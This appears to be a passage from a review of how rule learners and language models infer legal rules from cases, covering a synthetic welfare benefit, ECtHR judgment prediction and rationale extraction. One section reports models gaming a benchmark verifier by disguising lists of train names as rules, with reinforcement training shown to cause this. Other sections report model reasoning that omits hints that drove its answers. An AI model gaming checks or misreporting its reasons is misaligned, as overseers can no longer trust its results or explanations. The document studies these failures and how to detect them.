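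Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, to state count conditions and to decide cases. The share of rules it stated correctly rose from 0% to 97%, and its accuracy when deciding cases directly rose from 64% to 98%. It did about as well on the two forms it had not been trained on. Another copy, trained only to state rules, stated 96% of them correctly but decided cases no better than chance.

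*MIRAGE* (2024) had earlier found a gap in the same direction, with models noticeably worse at stating a rule than at predicting a new example from the same facts. In the text games of *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), models that stated the rules better also tended to play more efficiently, but the correlation was much stronger in people (0.85) than in models (0.54).

### Benchmarks with a hidden logical rule

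The largest benchmark for inferring logical rules, *SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025), also concerns abstract logic. It consists of 19,000 generated tasks about trains. Each task lists some trains with the properties of their cars and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model must write the shortest Prolog rule that separates the two groups. For example, the hidden rule might be that a train goes east if it has a long car.

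The tasks have 20 levels of difficulty. On the first five, each westbound train is nearly identical to an eastbound one and differs only in the facts that matter to the rule. These pairs serve the same purpose as single-failure cases. From level 6 onwards, the program draws the trains at random, and the rules become longer.

A program checks each answer by running it on the trains in the task, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. Such a list fits every example, like the theory with one rule per case that Johnston and Governatori rejected, but it is useless for a new train. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* that some models did this. GPT-5 once disguised the list as a rule under which a train goes east if it has any one of several cars, each identified by its number.

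To fix this, they rename all the trains and cars, keep their properties the same, and run the answer again. A rule about long cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. The table shows the share of tasks solved under this stricter check. The last column gives the number of hard tasks, out of 250, for which the model's answer passed only the original check.

| Model | Released | Easy | Medium | Hard | Answers that relied on names |
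|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 100% | 77% | 50% | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | August 2025 | 100% | 74% | 44% | 59 |
| GPT-5 nano | August 2025 | 74% | 12% | 3% | 184 |
| Ministral 3 14B | Late 2025 | 74% | 17% | 7% | 0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Late 2025 | 60% | 11% | 2% | 7 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 31% | 2% | 1% | 0 |

With only the original check, GPT-5 nano would have scored about 77% on the hard tasks and beaten GPT-5. Its score on those tasks is only 2% on the benchmark's own leaderboard, which evidently excluded such answers in some way.

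*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* traces the behaviour to training that rewards a model whenever its answer passes an automatic check. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and changed only the check that decided the reward. The copy trained with the original check learned after about 250 steps to earn rewards without finding rules, while the copy trained with the renaming check did not. This is good evidence for one small model, but OpenAI has not described how it trained GPT-5, so extending the explanation to that family assumes similar training.

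A model can pass the renaming check without finding the hidden rule. Both checks use only the trains the model has already seen, so any wrong rule that fits all of them will pass. Similarly, a model that learned the welfare benefit rules from mixed-failure data could pass with a pension age of 60 for everybody.

*InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this weakness. Its rules change letters in a string, for example by turning *a* into *b* whenever it follows *b*. For each such rule, a certain set of examples is mathematically guaranteed to be enough to identify it. For the example rule, the set is all strings of up to two letters, and only *ba* changes, becoming *bb*. Each rule also has a unique shortest form, so a program can compare a model's answer directly with the true rule. Hua and colleagues report that even o3-mini (January 2025) struggled with the simplest classes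 of rules.

Their paper also shows, unintentionally, how hard it is to tell whether two rules are equivalent. It presents a longer rule, which changes *a* after *ab* and after *bb*, as equivalent to the rule above. But the two rules differ on the string *ba*, which the longer rule leaves unchanged because only one letter comes before the *a*.

More reasoning often helps with such tasks. GPT-5 mini solved 8% of the hard train tasks at low effort and 44% at high effort. But more reasoning may not help models learn exceptions. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) had models infer the rules of modified games from examples. Most models were over 90% accurate on the ordinary rules. On one hidden rule in chess, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 (both 2024) scored between 55% and 65%, while comparable reasoning models scored below 25%. Since legal rules have many exceptions,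 this would be an important weakness if it persisted in newer models.

### Comparison with inductive logic programming

An inductive logic programming system searches for a rule systematically, whereas a language model can guess one from its training. *ALBI* (2026) combines the two approaches. A language model proposes a logic program, a checker tests it on the examples, and the model uses any failures to revise it. On the benchmark tasks of Popper, an established inductive logic programming system, *ALBI* needed only 1.4 to 1.7 rounds on average.

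Popper was still 3 to 20 times faster. It is also guaranteed to find a solution if one exists within the limits the user sets, such as a maximum number of conditions. *ALBI* needs less guidance, because the user specifies only which facts and relations a rule may mention. The language model can also propose a wider range of rules, because it can use operations the user never listed, such as negation.

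*ALBI* solved every task, but all of them came from Popper's own test suite, so Popper could already solve them. The language model's training data may also have included material on inductive logic programming problems. The comparison therefore shows that a language model can shorten the search, but not that it finds rules a symbolic learner would miss.

### Planting an influence and looking for it in the reasons

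If a model's written reasons reliably identified what drove its decisions, they could conveniently replace dedicated test sets. Experimenters test whether they do by introducing an influence themselves. *Lie to Me* (2026), for example, gives models multiple-choice questions with hints that point to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes how to count the results. The experimenter keeps only the questions on which the model switches to the hinted answer, because on the others the hint may have had no effect to report. Another language model then judges whether the written reasoning gives the hint as a reason. Searching the reasoning for mentions of the hint would not be enough, since a model can mention a hint without relying on it. According to *Thought Branches* (2025), earlier experiments of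 this kind found that hints shifted a model's answers even when its reasoning never mentioned them.

Researchers disagree about how serious such omissions are. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An incomplete account may still correctly describe other steps that led to the answer. In a legal rationale, though, an omission can be serious, because the missing influence might be the applicant's nationality.

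*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) kept the facts of each legal case fixed, replaced the governing statute or precedent with an unrelated one, and measured whether the verdicts of seven open language models (8 to 70 billion parameters) changed. When asked to name the governing authority, the models were correct in 67% to 100% of their answers. Yet replacing it changed the verdict in at most 22% of cases on a benchmark about the holdings of US courts. The share was 30% to 77% for cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court, and 43% to 50% for contracts.

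An unchanged verdict suggests that the original verdict rested on something other than the authority the model cited, such as the facts alone or the model's prior information about similar cases. Leaving the verdict unchanged can still be correct if the statute is irrelevant.

A model's stated reasons sometimes reveal an influence that researchers planted. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), a model decides a request under a written policy and sees three similar past cases. In one example, the model approved the request in none of six attempts when the past cases showed no decisions. When all three were labeled "approve", it approved the request in all six attempts and cited "similar past cases" as a reason. The labels influenced every model tested, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, both from 2026. An office that used such a system could therefore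 repeat its earlier mistakes even with the correct policy in the prompt.

Even perfectly faithful reasons would only reveal which rule a model applies, and that rule could still be wrong.

### Rules the model may already know

A language model can also state the correct rule without having learned it from the cases. The welfare benefit uses the pensionable ages that the UK state pension had for decades, and the Dutch civil code and the benefit's own conditions and data are public. A language model may well have read the complete ground-truth rule, which the networks and rule learners in the earlier experiments could not have done.

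*Legal Rule Induction*, which tests models on real Chinese judgments, shows how hard it is to exclude this possibility. Legal researchers wrote reference rules for 216 sets of judgments. Some rules were explicit in legislation, while others were implicit in what courts did, such as a tendency to sentence men more harshly than women for comparable offences. The researchers removed all citations of legislation from the judgments so that the models would have to infer the rules rather than recall them.

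Every model found a larger share of the explicit rules than of the implicit ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) found 75% of the explicit rules and 43% of the implicit ones, while o3-mini found 46% and 14%. *Legal Rule Induction* also had models check their rules against the cases and look for more rules. With this procedure, DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) found 85% of the explicit rules and 65% of the implicit ones, but only 57% of the rules it proposed matched a reference rule.

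Prior knowledge would produce this pattern, because a model can remember legislation even when nobody cites it. But the cases also contained better evidence for the explicit rules, because the researchers kept an explicit rule only if it applied to every case in a set, whereas an implicit rule needed to apply to just over half. The results don't distinguish between these two explanations.

Invented rules can separate reasoning from memorization. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an older experiment in which a 2022 version of GPT-3 had some knowledge of US legislation but did poorly at applying simple statutes that the researchers had made up. The tasks about trains in SLR-Bench are entirely synthetic and use different rules for training and testing. Steging and colleagues generate new puzzles from 474 names and 90 statements, so a model cannot have memorized the answers.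 The experiment on past cases included policies of fictional organizations.

The same approach would work for the welfare benefit. An experimenter could set the pensionable age at 57 for women and 71 for men, reverse the distance condition, and generate new cases. A model that had learned from the cases would output the new ages, while one that relied on memory would output 60 and 65. Replacing "age" and "spouse" with neutral labels would remove further clues.

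However, the invented version has to be as difficult as the real one. *MemoReason* (2026) criticizes earlier studies for comparing fictitious questions with an unrelated factual set, since any difference in scores might then come from the questions themselves. Its own factual and fictitious versions are built from the same templates, so they have the same document structure and question logic.

A model's knowledge of the law is often useful in practice, but it becomes a problem when the aim is to find out whether officials follow a rule that differs from the written law. The model may output the written rule even if the officials' decisions contradict it.

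## Real court decisions, where the true rule is unknown

Most of the experiments used decisions that a program had generated from a rule. An obvious objection is that such data are simpler than real law. In the invented welfare benefit, twelve recorded facts settle every claim, every decision is correct, and nobody has to interpret the rule's wording, whereas a judge may have to decide whether a lawsuit took an unreasonably long time. Steging, Renooij and Verheij, who use the invented benefit, note in *Taking the Law More Seriously by Investigating Design Choices in Machine Learning* that real law changes over time, contains wrong decisions and requires arguments for its decisions.

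In their guide to the benefit data, Steging and colleagues also concede that dividing the refusals equally among the conditions may be unrealistic. They reply that the experiment needed cases with a known rationale, because otherwise nobody could check whether a network had found it. This is a good reason for the method, but it does not show that the results apply to real cases. The networks ignored age and distance largely because so few refusals depended on them, and Bench-Capon himself thought that real claims would include more borderline cases.

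Research on the European Court of Human Rights shows how much one can check without a known rule.

### Predicting violations

The court hears complaints that a state has violated someone's rights under the European Convention on Human Rights. Its judgments have separate sections for the procedure (how the application passed through the court), the facts, the legal reasoning and the decision. In violation prediction, a model is usually given the facts and predicts whether the court found a violation of any article of the Convention, or of a particular article.

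Court staff write the facts and do not finalise them until the court has decided, so the wording may hint at the outcome. The facts may also contain too little information to determine the verdict. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Human Performance on the AI Legal Case Verdict Classification Task*, found that people could not classify verdicts accurately from the facts alone, whatever their legal background. Even a perfect learner might therefore be unable to recover the court's rule from them.

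High accuracy is also easy to achieve when most cases have the same outcome. Bex, a professor of data science and the judiciary, points out that anyone can predict criminal verdicts very accurately, because more than 90% of the criminal cases that reach a decision in court end in conviction. In the human rights data that Steging and colleagues used, 81.55% of the cases are violations, so a model that always predicts a violation is right that often. They recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always gives the same answer.

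For example, one of their systems combined nine models, each trained on one article, and predicted a violation if any of the nine did. It was about 89% accurate, but always predicting a violation would have been about 91% accurate on the same cases. The system predicted a violation in 64.6% of the cases where the court had found none.

The paper also reports that the coefficient ranks its models differently from accuracy even when half of the cases are violations. This difference appears to come from a misprint, because the printed coefficients are shifted one column from the accuracies. Once they are realigned, each coefficient is close to twice the accuracy minus one, so the two measures rank the models nearly the same way.

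### Marked passages in place of a rule

To examine a model's reasons, which neither measure reveals, researchers compare the passages the model relies on with those that the court or a legal expert considers important.

Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021), in *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, did this with 11,000 cases, using 9,000 for training and 1,000 for the final test. Their model predicted which of 40 articles the applicant had accused the state of violating, which they considered easier than predicting the ruling. For every case, a program marked the paragraphs of the facts that the court cited in its decision. For 50 of the test cases, a lawyer also marked the paragraphs that supported the allegations.

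The model had to choose its own paragraphs as part of making a prediction:

1. A language model called BERT converts each paragraph into a list of numbers.
2. A second component gives each paragraph a score between 0 and 1, and discards those that score 0.5 or less.
3. A third component predicts the alleged violations from the remaining paragraphs.

Training penalised the model for wrong predictions and for keeping too many or too few paragraphs. The second penalty was proportional to |0.3 − share kept|, because the court cited about 30% of paragraphs on average. The best version added a penalty if the model's selection did not lead to better predictions than a random one.

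For each case, Chalkidis and colleagues took as many of the model's top-ranked paragraphs as the lawyer had marked and calculated the share that the lawyer had also marked. The best version of the model scored 53.6%, compared with 35.1% for randomly chosen paragraphs. Agreement with the paragraphs the court cited was lower, at 45.1%, compared with 30.2% for random choice.

The lawyer's comments explain some of the disagreement. The models tended to treat any mention of health problems or medical examinations as support for an allegation of torture, even without concrete evidence. But the lawyer thought that just some of the marked paragraphs would often have been enough to justify an allegation, so a model could miss several and still have a sound reason. The court's citations were a poorer standard, because they left out relevant paragraphs and included some for technical reasons.

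### Removing misleading cues

Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, looked for cues that predict the outcome but have no legal relevance. They found such cues in a dataset from 2019. About 2,600 of its 7,000 training cases were inadmissible, meaning the court had rejected them on formal grounds without examining the complaint, but the dataset labelled them "no violation". The facts in these cases nearly always began with a standard sentence about who represented the applicant. The paragraph numbers were also lower, because no procedure section came first.

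An ordinary model trained on these data had an F1 score of about 81. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives found, and 100 is perfect. Deleting the paragraph numbers from the test cases lowered the score to 51. Inserting the word "represented" into the facts of a violation case could reverse the prediction.

To find more such cues, the researchers trained simple decision trees on the words in each case and collected the words the trees used. One of them, an expert on the court, then picked out those with no legal relevance. The researchers added the length of the facts and the accused state to the list of cues. They then trained the model to predict the outcome while making its internal representation of a case useless for guessing the cues. In simplified form, training minimises

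error on outcome − λ₁ × error on state − λ₂ × error on length − λ₃ × error on words

where the λs set the importance of hiding each cue. The table gives the average agreement with expert-marked paragraphs in per cent, measured in much the same way as in 2021.

| What the model predicts | Random paragraphs | Ordinary model | Without paragraph numbers | With all known cues suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
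| Whether there was any violation | 28.2 | 29.7 | 31.5 | 34.5 |
| Which articles the applicant invoked | 36.7 | 39.1 | 41.5 | 44.8 |
| Which articles the state violated | 36.7 | 40.1 | 41.9 | 46.0 |
| The same, given the articles invoked | 36.7 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 44.9 |

On the first task, the ordinary model's paragraphs matched the expert's barely better than random paragraphs did. Suppressing the cues improved agreement with the expert by about five points but left the F1 score almost unchanged, at 81.5. Bench-Capon found the same pattern in 1993, when retraining gave his networks a better rationale without raising their accuracy on the original test data.

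The gains over the ordinary model are consistent across the four tasks, but they are only one to two times the standard errors, which are about three points. Each set of markings covers only 50 cases. The last three rows also reuse the 2021 lawyer's markings, which identified support for allegations rather than rulings. Santosh and colleagues knew of no measurement of how closely several experts would agree. If two lawyers typically shared only 60% of their choices, 46% would be a much better result than if they shared 90%.

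Steging and colleagues later measured how design choices in such studies affect performance. They deliberately left justification aside, but one of their results bears on it. They trained four kinds of model on the procedure section alone, which describes how the application passed through the court rather than the events behind it. These models had correlation coefficients between 0.39 and 0.45, compared with 0.46 to 0.51 for models trained on the facts. Models can evidently predict many outcomes from text that contains little of what should decide them.

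The same study compared models trained only on earlier cases with models trained on a random mixture of earlier and later ones. For fair-trial cases decided since 2000, the coefficients differed by at most about 0.03. Training on 35 years of past cases instead of five also made little difference. Steging and colleagues suggest that the court's interpretation stayed fairly stable. But stable drafting habits could produce the same result if the models relied on cues in the wording.

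### What an expert made of the extracts in 2026

*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) reports further errors in the 2019 dataset. Of the 5,263 cases labelled "no violation", only 1,143 (22%) were labelled correctly. Most of the others were inadmissible, and in some the court had found a violation but the labelling program did not recognise the wording. The 2021 dataset had far fewer errors. Generated data cannot have this problem, because its labels come from the rule itself.

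The researchers built a new dataset and trained LEGAL-BERT, a 2020 language model for legal text, on 1,573 violations and as many non-violations, reaching an F1 score of 77. They then used two tools to extract the passages behind its predictions. MaRC searches for a short selection of text that leads the model to the same prediction on its own and whose removal changes that prediction. ISR tries several ways of scoring words and keeps the passages whose removal changes the prediction most.

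One legal expert marked the important passages in ten cases where the court had found a violation. Another expert then saw only extracts chosen by the first expert or by a tool, and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were enough to establish one. ISR's extracts failed both tests in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's in seven. Many were meaningless fragments such as "stated that, based".

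Yet MaRC had done well on automatic measures of whether an extract reflects the model's reasons. These compare the model's confidence *p* in its prediction from the full text, from the extracts alone and from the text without them:

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, *p*(full text) − *p*(extracts))

comprehensiveness = max(0, *p*(full text) − *p*(text without extracts))

After adjustment for the score of a blank text, MaRC scored 0.61 and 0.78, while random extracts scored 0.25 and 0.45. Namazov and colleagues conclude that the model's reasons differ substantially from those of experts.

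The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the problem may lie in the tools as well as the model. When the model was given only MaRC's extracts, its F1 score fell from 77 to 58, compared with 51 for random extracts, so the extracts cannot have contained everything it used. In one set of ISR extracts, about half of the 25 fragments include what appear to be running paragraph numbers, the cue that Santosh and colleagues had removed four years earlier. The model may still have been using these numbers, or the tool may tend to select the beginnings of paragraphs.

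Experts' time is expensive, so the researchers also tried three language models from 2023 and 2024 as evaluators. The models' agreement with the second expert never exceeded a kappa of 0.40 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and that figure is uncertain because there were so few cases. No experiment here asked an expert to assess the reasons given by a current language model.

### Fixing the legal structure in advance

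*Reasoning with Legal Cases* (Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2022) sets out another approach, in which experts write the legal structure and a model only identifies the legal factors in a case. The outcome then follows by logic. Building the structure takes substantial work, which Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe in *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases*.

In *Combining a Legal Knowledge Model with Machine Learning* (Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2023), the structure covers Article 6, the right to a fair trial. At the top, it has the same form as the welfare benefit:

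no violation ⇔ fair ∧ public hearing ∧ reasonable time ∧ presumption of innocence ∧ minimum rights

Each of these five issues depends on more specific factors, 18 in all, which in turn depend on 34 basic ones. For example, a trial took a reasonable time only if there were no unreasonable delays, and delays count as reasonable if the applicant caused them or they were justified.

The researchers had 27 law students label 695 judgments. The students read the court's reasoning and recorded which issues and factors it discussed and whether each was satisfied. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of about 0.56. The researchers then used 673 of the judgments to train and test a separate BERT model for each issue and factor, using only the facts of each case as input.

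| Level | Number of models | Average accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer | Correlation coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues | 5 | 81.0% | 78.9% | 0.34 |
| Intermediate factors | 18 | 88.2% | 89.0% | 0.30 |
| Basic factors | 34 | 88.2% | 90.0% | 0.32 |

The coefficients show that the models learned something, but on the two lower levels they were slightly less accurate than if they had always given the more common answer, usually that the factor was not relevant. The researchers derived the labels for the basic factors from the level above with a fixed formula, rather than having the students label them.

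The models also had an easier task than the structure requires. Mumford and colleagues merged "satisfied" and "not satisfied" into a single label, so a model learned only whether an issue came up. In a case about a seven-year lawsuit, it might correctly report that reasonable time was at issue, but the structure cannot produce an outcome without a finding on whether seven years was too long. The accuracies therefore do not show how often the hybrid would reach the right decision.

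### What these checks would find in the welfare benefit

We can see what each substitute would miss by applying it to the invented benefit. If the benefit's true rule were secret, a lawyer could still mark the relevant facts in each claim, a tester could delete facts and see whether the decision changes, or students could label each condition as met or not met so that a separate model could learn each one.

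| Fault | Marked facts | Deleting facts | A separate label for each condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model ignores distance | Found, if the lawyer marks distance | Found | Found |
| The model relies on a noise feature | Found | Found, if somebody tries that feature | Possibly missed |
| The model uses a pensionable age of 45 | Missed | Missed | Found, if enough labelled applicants are between 45 and 65 |
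| The office follows an unwritten rule | Looks like an error by the model | Found, if somebody suspects it | Missed |

The first two checks can show which facts a model uses, but not whether it applies the right threshold or combines the facts correctly. SHAP had the same limitation. Labels for each condition come closest to a dedicated test set, although they can test only the borderline cases in the data. Somebody must also know the conditions to label them, so the labels cannot show whether a learner would have found the structure by itself.

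An unwritten rule is the hardest to detect, because the experts who supply the standard may not know about it. Santosh and colleagues treated the identity of the accused state as a misleading cue, reasoning that judges do not base a finding of violation on which government is accused. If the court did treat some governments more strictly, training the model to disregard the state would remove the evidence of that rule.

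## Which forms of rule each learner finds, and why

Researchers can list the conditions missed by every learner that they have tried on the invented welfare benefit, which nobody can do with real judgments. In the table, "found" means that the learner refuses applicants who fail the condition, apart from small errors in a threshold.

| Condition | Networks (1993) | Association rules | HeRO | CN2 | ABCN2 |
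|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | Probably found | Only in rules for awards | Found | Found | Found |
| Absence | Probably found | Only in rules for awards | Found | Found | Found |
| Capital | Roughly found | Only in rules for awards | Found | Found | Found |
| Contributions (count) | Not tested | Only in rules for awards | Missed | Partly found | Partly found |
| Age and sex | Mostly missed, partly found after retraining | Partly found | Partly found | Partly found | Partly found |
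| Distance (either-or) | Missed, nearly found after retraining | Partly found | Partly found | Missed | Found |

Some of these cells are hard to compare. The researchers gave the association-rule program and HeRO the thresholds for age, capital and distance, while CN2 had to find them. The association-rule program's data also had no noise features, and Možina and colleagues left it out of their comparison because its set-up was so different. ABCN2 had an expert's help. The evidence on the networks is indirect, and Bench-Capon never tested whether they required four contributions rather than three.

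HeRO's distance rule covers only half of the condition, and it is unclear which half. Johnston and Governatori printed it as a rule about in-patients, while Možina and colleagues reproduce it as a rule that refuses people who live far from an out-patient. Both versions reverse the condition.

Steging and colleagues ranked the conditions by expected difficulty for a neural network, with contributions in the middle and distance last. The symbolic learners do not follow that order. HeRO found half of the distance condition and nothing about contributions, while CN2 did the reverse. Three causes explain the results better than a single scale of difficulty: the learner's language may be unable to express a condition briefly, its search may never try the right combination of facts, or the cases may contain no evidence that the condition matters.

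### Expression: a count that takes ten rules

CN2 and HeRO need ten refusal rules to express "at least four contributions out of five", whereas a network needs one inequality. A requirement of at least *k* facts out of *n* fails as soon as *n* − *k* + 1 of them are missing, so the number of rules is:

*n*! / ((*n* − *k* + 1)! × (*k* − 1)!)

This gives ten rules with two tests each for four out of five, and 120 rules with three tests each for eight out of ten.

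Dividing a condition into many rules also divides the evidence for it. By Bench-Capon's even-chance estimate, about four of CN2's 1,680 training cases would fail on contributions alone. Each of the ten rules would apply to only one or two of those four, and CN2 was set to reject any rule that covered fewer than two cases. A learner that could count would have all four as evidence for a single rule.

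Možina and colleagues support this explanation by citing the networks' better performance on contributions. Their evidence is Bench-Capon's list of influential features, which probably describes the qualifying applicants rather than the networks' decisions. Rijsbosch's modern networks are better evidence because, after training on single failures, they handled contributions more accurately than age or distance.

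*The MONK's Problems* (Thrun, Bala and colleagues, 1991) compares the two kinds of learner directly by testing a range of learning programs on three invented rules about robots. Each robot has six attributes, such as head shape and jacket colour, giving 432 possible robots. Under the second rule, a robot belongs to the group if exactly two of its attributes have the first value on their lists, for example a round head and a red jacket. Expressing this takes fifteen plain if-then rules, one for each pair of attributes, and each must also check that the other four attributes do not have their first value.

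The programs learned from 169 robots and then classified all 432. The accuracies come from Thrun's (1991) *International Comparison of Learning Algorithms*, except the last, which follows from the fact that only 142 robots satisfy the rule.

| Learner | Type | Accuracy on the count rule |
|---|---|---|
| Back-propagation | Neural network | 100% |
| AQ17-DCI | Rule learner that constructs new features | 100% |
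| mFOIL | Inductive logic programming | 69.2% |
| CN2 | Rule learner | 69.0% |
| ID3 | Decision tree | 67.9% |
| Always answering "no" | | 67.1% |

CN2 and mFOIL did hardly better than a program that had learned nothing. AQ17-DCI succeeded because it can construct new features from the original ones, including a count of the attributes that have their first value. With that feature, it can express the whole rule as a single test of whether the count equals two.

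The comparison somewhat favors AQ17-DCI, because its developers reported results only for whichever of their programs suited each problem. But it does show that a symbolic learner can find a count condition once its language includes counting. Možina and colleagues suggest the same remedy for the contributions condition.

### Search: two facts that are uninformative alone

CN2's language can express the distance condition with only two rules of two tests each, but those rules are hard to find. The table shows how many applicants in 2,400 mixed-failure cases would qualify for the benefit, by patient type and distance. It assumes that short and long distances are equally common, as are in-patients and out-patients.

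| | Lives near | Lives far away | Any distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-patient | 600 of 850 (71%) | 0 of 350 (0%) | 600 of 1,200 (50%) |
| Out-patient | 0 of 350 (0%) | 600 of 850 (71%) | 600 of 1,200 (50%) |
| Either type | 600 of 1,200 (50%) | 600 of 1,200 (50%) | 1,200 of 2,400 (50%) |

Patient type and distance together are enough to identify 700 refusals with certainty, but either one alone allows only a guess.

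CN2 extends only its highest-scoring rules. "Refuse visitors of in-patients" scores 601/1,202, or 0.5. Adding "who live far away" would raise the score to 351/352, or 0.997, almost as high as the rule about marriage. But CN2 reaches the longer rule only if it first keeps a rule with one of the two conditions. Both of those shorter rules score no better than an average noise feature, and some noise features will score higher by chance, so CN2 may discard both.

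The other two symbolic learners in the comparison found half of the condition without help because they search differently. The association-rule program discards a combination of facts only if it is too rare, so it counts the combination of "far" and "in-patient" even though neither fact predicts the outcome on its own. HeRO drops an unfinished rule only if the rule corrects too few errors to beat the best rule found so far. A rule that refuses all visitors of in-patients creates as many errors as it corrects, but it corrects many, so HeRO can still extend it once the stronger rules are in place.

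Decision trees have the same weakness as CN2, because they usually choose one test at a time. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) proves that trees built this way perform badly on a pure either-or rule unless the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of features. It proves a similar result for combinations of many such trees.

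A rough calculation shows why. If no test looks better than the others, the tree in effect picks one at random, and each pick splits the remaining cases in two. With 2,400 cases, it can do this about eleven times before it runs out of cases to split. If two of 64 yes-or-no features matter, eleven random picks will include at least one of them only about 32% of the time. Picking one would be enough, because distance predicts the outcome well among visitors of in-patients.

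CN2 can find such a combination when it has few tests to choose from. The first of the three robot rules accepts any robot whose head and body have the same shape, or whose jacket is red. Neither shape is informative alone, since half of the robots with any given head or body shape belong to the group. Yet CN2 scored 100%, while several decision-tree programs scored between 75% and 83%. The robots' attributes have only 17 possible values in total, so CN2 has far fewer tests to consider than it does for a benefit with 52 noise features.

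An expert's reason solves the problem by giving the learner both facts at once. ABCN2 learned from the same cases as CN2, in the same language, and found both halves of the distance condition. The data therefore contained enough evidence for both rules, and CN2 missed them because of its search.

Another solution is to analyze only successful claims, as Dale and Bench-Capon's data-mining tool did. This works because, among applicants who qualify, patient type determines which distances are possible.

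### Evidence: conditions that decide no case

The higher pension age for men is easy to express, and it is not hard to find once a learner has a rule about age. The symbolic learners missed it because nothing in their cases favored including it. A better rule language or search method would not have helped, and the expert's reasons did not help either.

Adding cases that fail only the condition in question improved the networks' rationale in both Bench-Capon's experiment and the replication by Steging and colleagues.

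| Cause | Clearest example | Remedy | Comparison that isolates the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression | Count conditions in CN2 | A language that includes counting | AQ17-DCI and CN2 on the same robots |
| Search | Distance in CN2 | A more thorough search, or an expert's reasons | ABCN2 and CN2 on the same applicants |
| Evidence | The pension age for men | Cases that fail only that condition | The same kind of network trained on mixed and on single failures |

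ABCN2 learned both distance rules from the expert's reasons, but it did not learn the complete contributions condition or the pension age for men, so using an expert's reasons does not replace the other remedies.

### What newer logic-learning programs can do

Inductive logic programming has advanced a great deal since mFOIL, and newer systems remove much of the difficulty with expression and search.

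ILASP, developed by Mark Law, Alessandra Russo and Krysia Broda, learns programs in a logic language that includes exceptions and counting. If the user defines the number of contributions paid, one short rule is enough to refuse everybody who paid fewer than four. ILASP looks for the shortest program that fits the examples, using only rules the user allows. It therefore doesn't reject half of an either-or condition just because that half looks useless. However, numerical thresholds can make the search very large, because each possible value adds candidate rules.

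Popper, developed by Andrew Cropper and Rolf Morel, proposes a program, tests it and uses each failure to exclude other programs. If the rule "refuse visitors of in-patients" refuses somebody who qualifies, every more general rule would make the same mistake, so Popper excludes them. It can still try the narrower rule that refuses only those visitors who live far away. In the original version, Popper could not learn exceptions expressed with "not", and users had to supply numerical values. Later extensions added negation and calculated thresholds from the examples.

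FOLD-R++, developed by Huaduo Wang and Gopal Gupta, learns default rules with exceptions and finds numerical thresholds itself. But it still has trouble with either-or conditions because it adds one test at a time, choosing whichever looks best at each step. It also has no built-in way to count, although a user could add the number of paid contributions as a feature.

These systems can recover known programs from examples. Popper, for instance, solves the tasks in the test suite that ALBI's developers later used. Success on those tasks is a poor guide to performance on the welfare benefit, which has 52 noise features and numerical thresholds. None of the three systems appears in Steging and colleagues' 2023 list of earlier experiments with the benefit data.

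The search should be manageable. With a count available, eight refusal rules express the whole benefit, each using at most two tests. The recent data have 55 numerical features and nine with two values. If a program tries ten thresholds in both directions for each numerical feature, and both values of each two-valued feature, it has 1,118 single tests and about 624,000 pairs to check, which a modern computer can do quickly. But with so many pairs, some will fit a handful of cases by chance, so rare grounds for refusal would be hard to distinguish from noise.

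A perfect search would not make up for missing evidence either. A learner that always finds the shortest program that fits Možina's learning data would omit the higher pension age for men, because no decision in that data depends on it.

### Whether readable rules are safer

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019). She argues that an explanation of an unreadable model cannot be completely faithful, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. She also disputes the common belief that readable models must be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful features. In one of her examples, a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences predicts reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that some US courts use. She adds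 that if many different models are almost equally accurate, at least one is likely to be simple.

The benefit experiments support her view on accuracy, since CN2's six rules and Bench-Capon's networks both scored 99%. The rules also made some faults easier to find, such as CN2's odd refusal of applicants over 89.

When many models are equally accurate, it is hard to tell which one gives the true rationale. If a model has the other five conditions right, it can set the pension age for men anywhere from 60 to 65 without changing any decision in Možina's learning data. That gives six readable sets of rules with the same accuracy, and only someone who knows the law can tell which is right.

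HeRO's two equally accurate theories are a subtler example. One awards the benefit by default and the other refuses it. As printed, they give the same decision on every complete record, but they differ when a file does not state whether the applicant is married to the patient. The first theory then awards the benefit because nothing shows that the applicant is unmarried, while the second refuses it because nothing shows a marriage. The choice between them depends on who has the burden of proof, which cannot be learned from complete records. Steging and colleagues suggest that looking for reasons to refuse may be the better approach.

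Readability also depends on the reader and on the length of the rules. Johnston and Governatori think lawyers without training in computer science find ordinary logical rules and decision trees hard to interpret, which is one reason they chose defeasible logic. They concede that if the true rule is very complex, HeRO's output may be too complex for a person to check, in which case HeRO has no particular advantage over an unreadable model.

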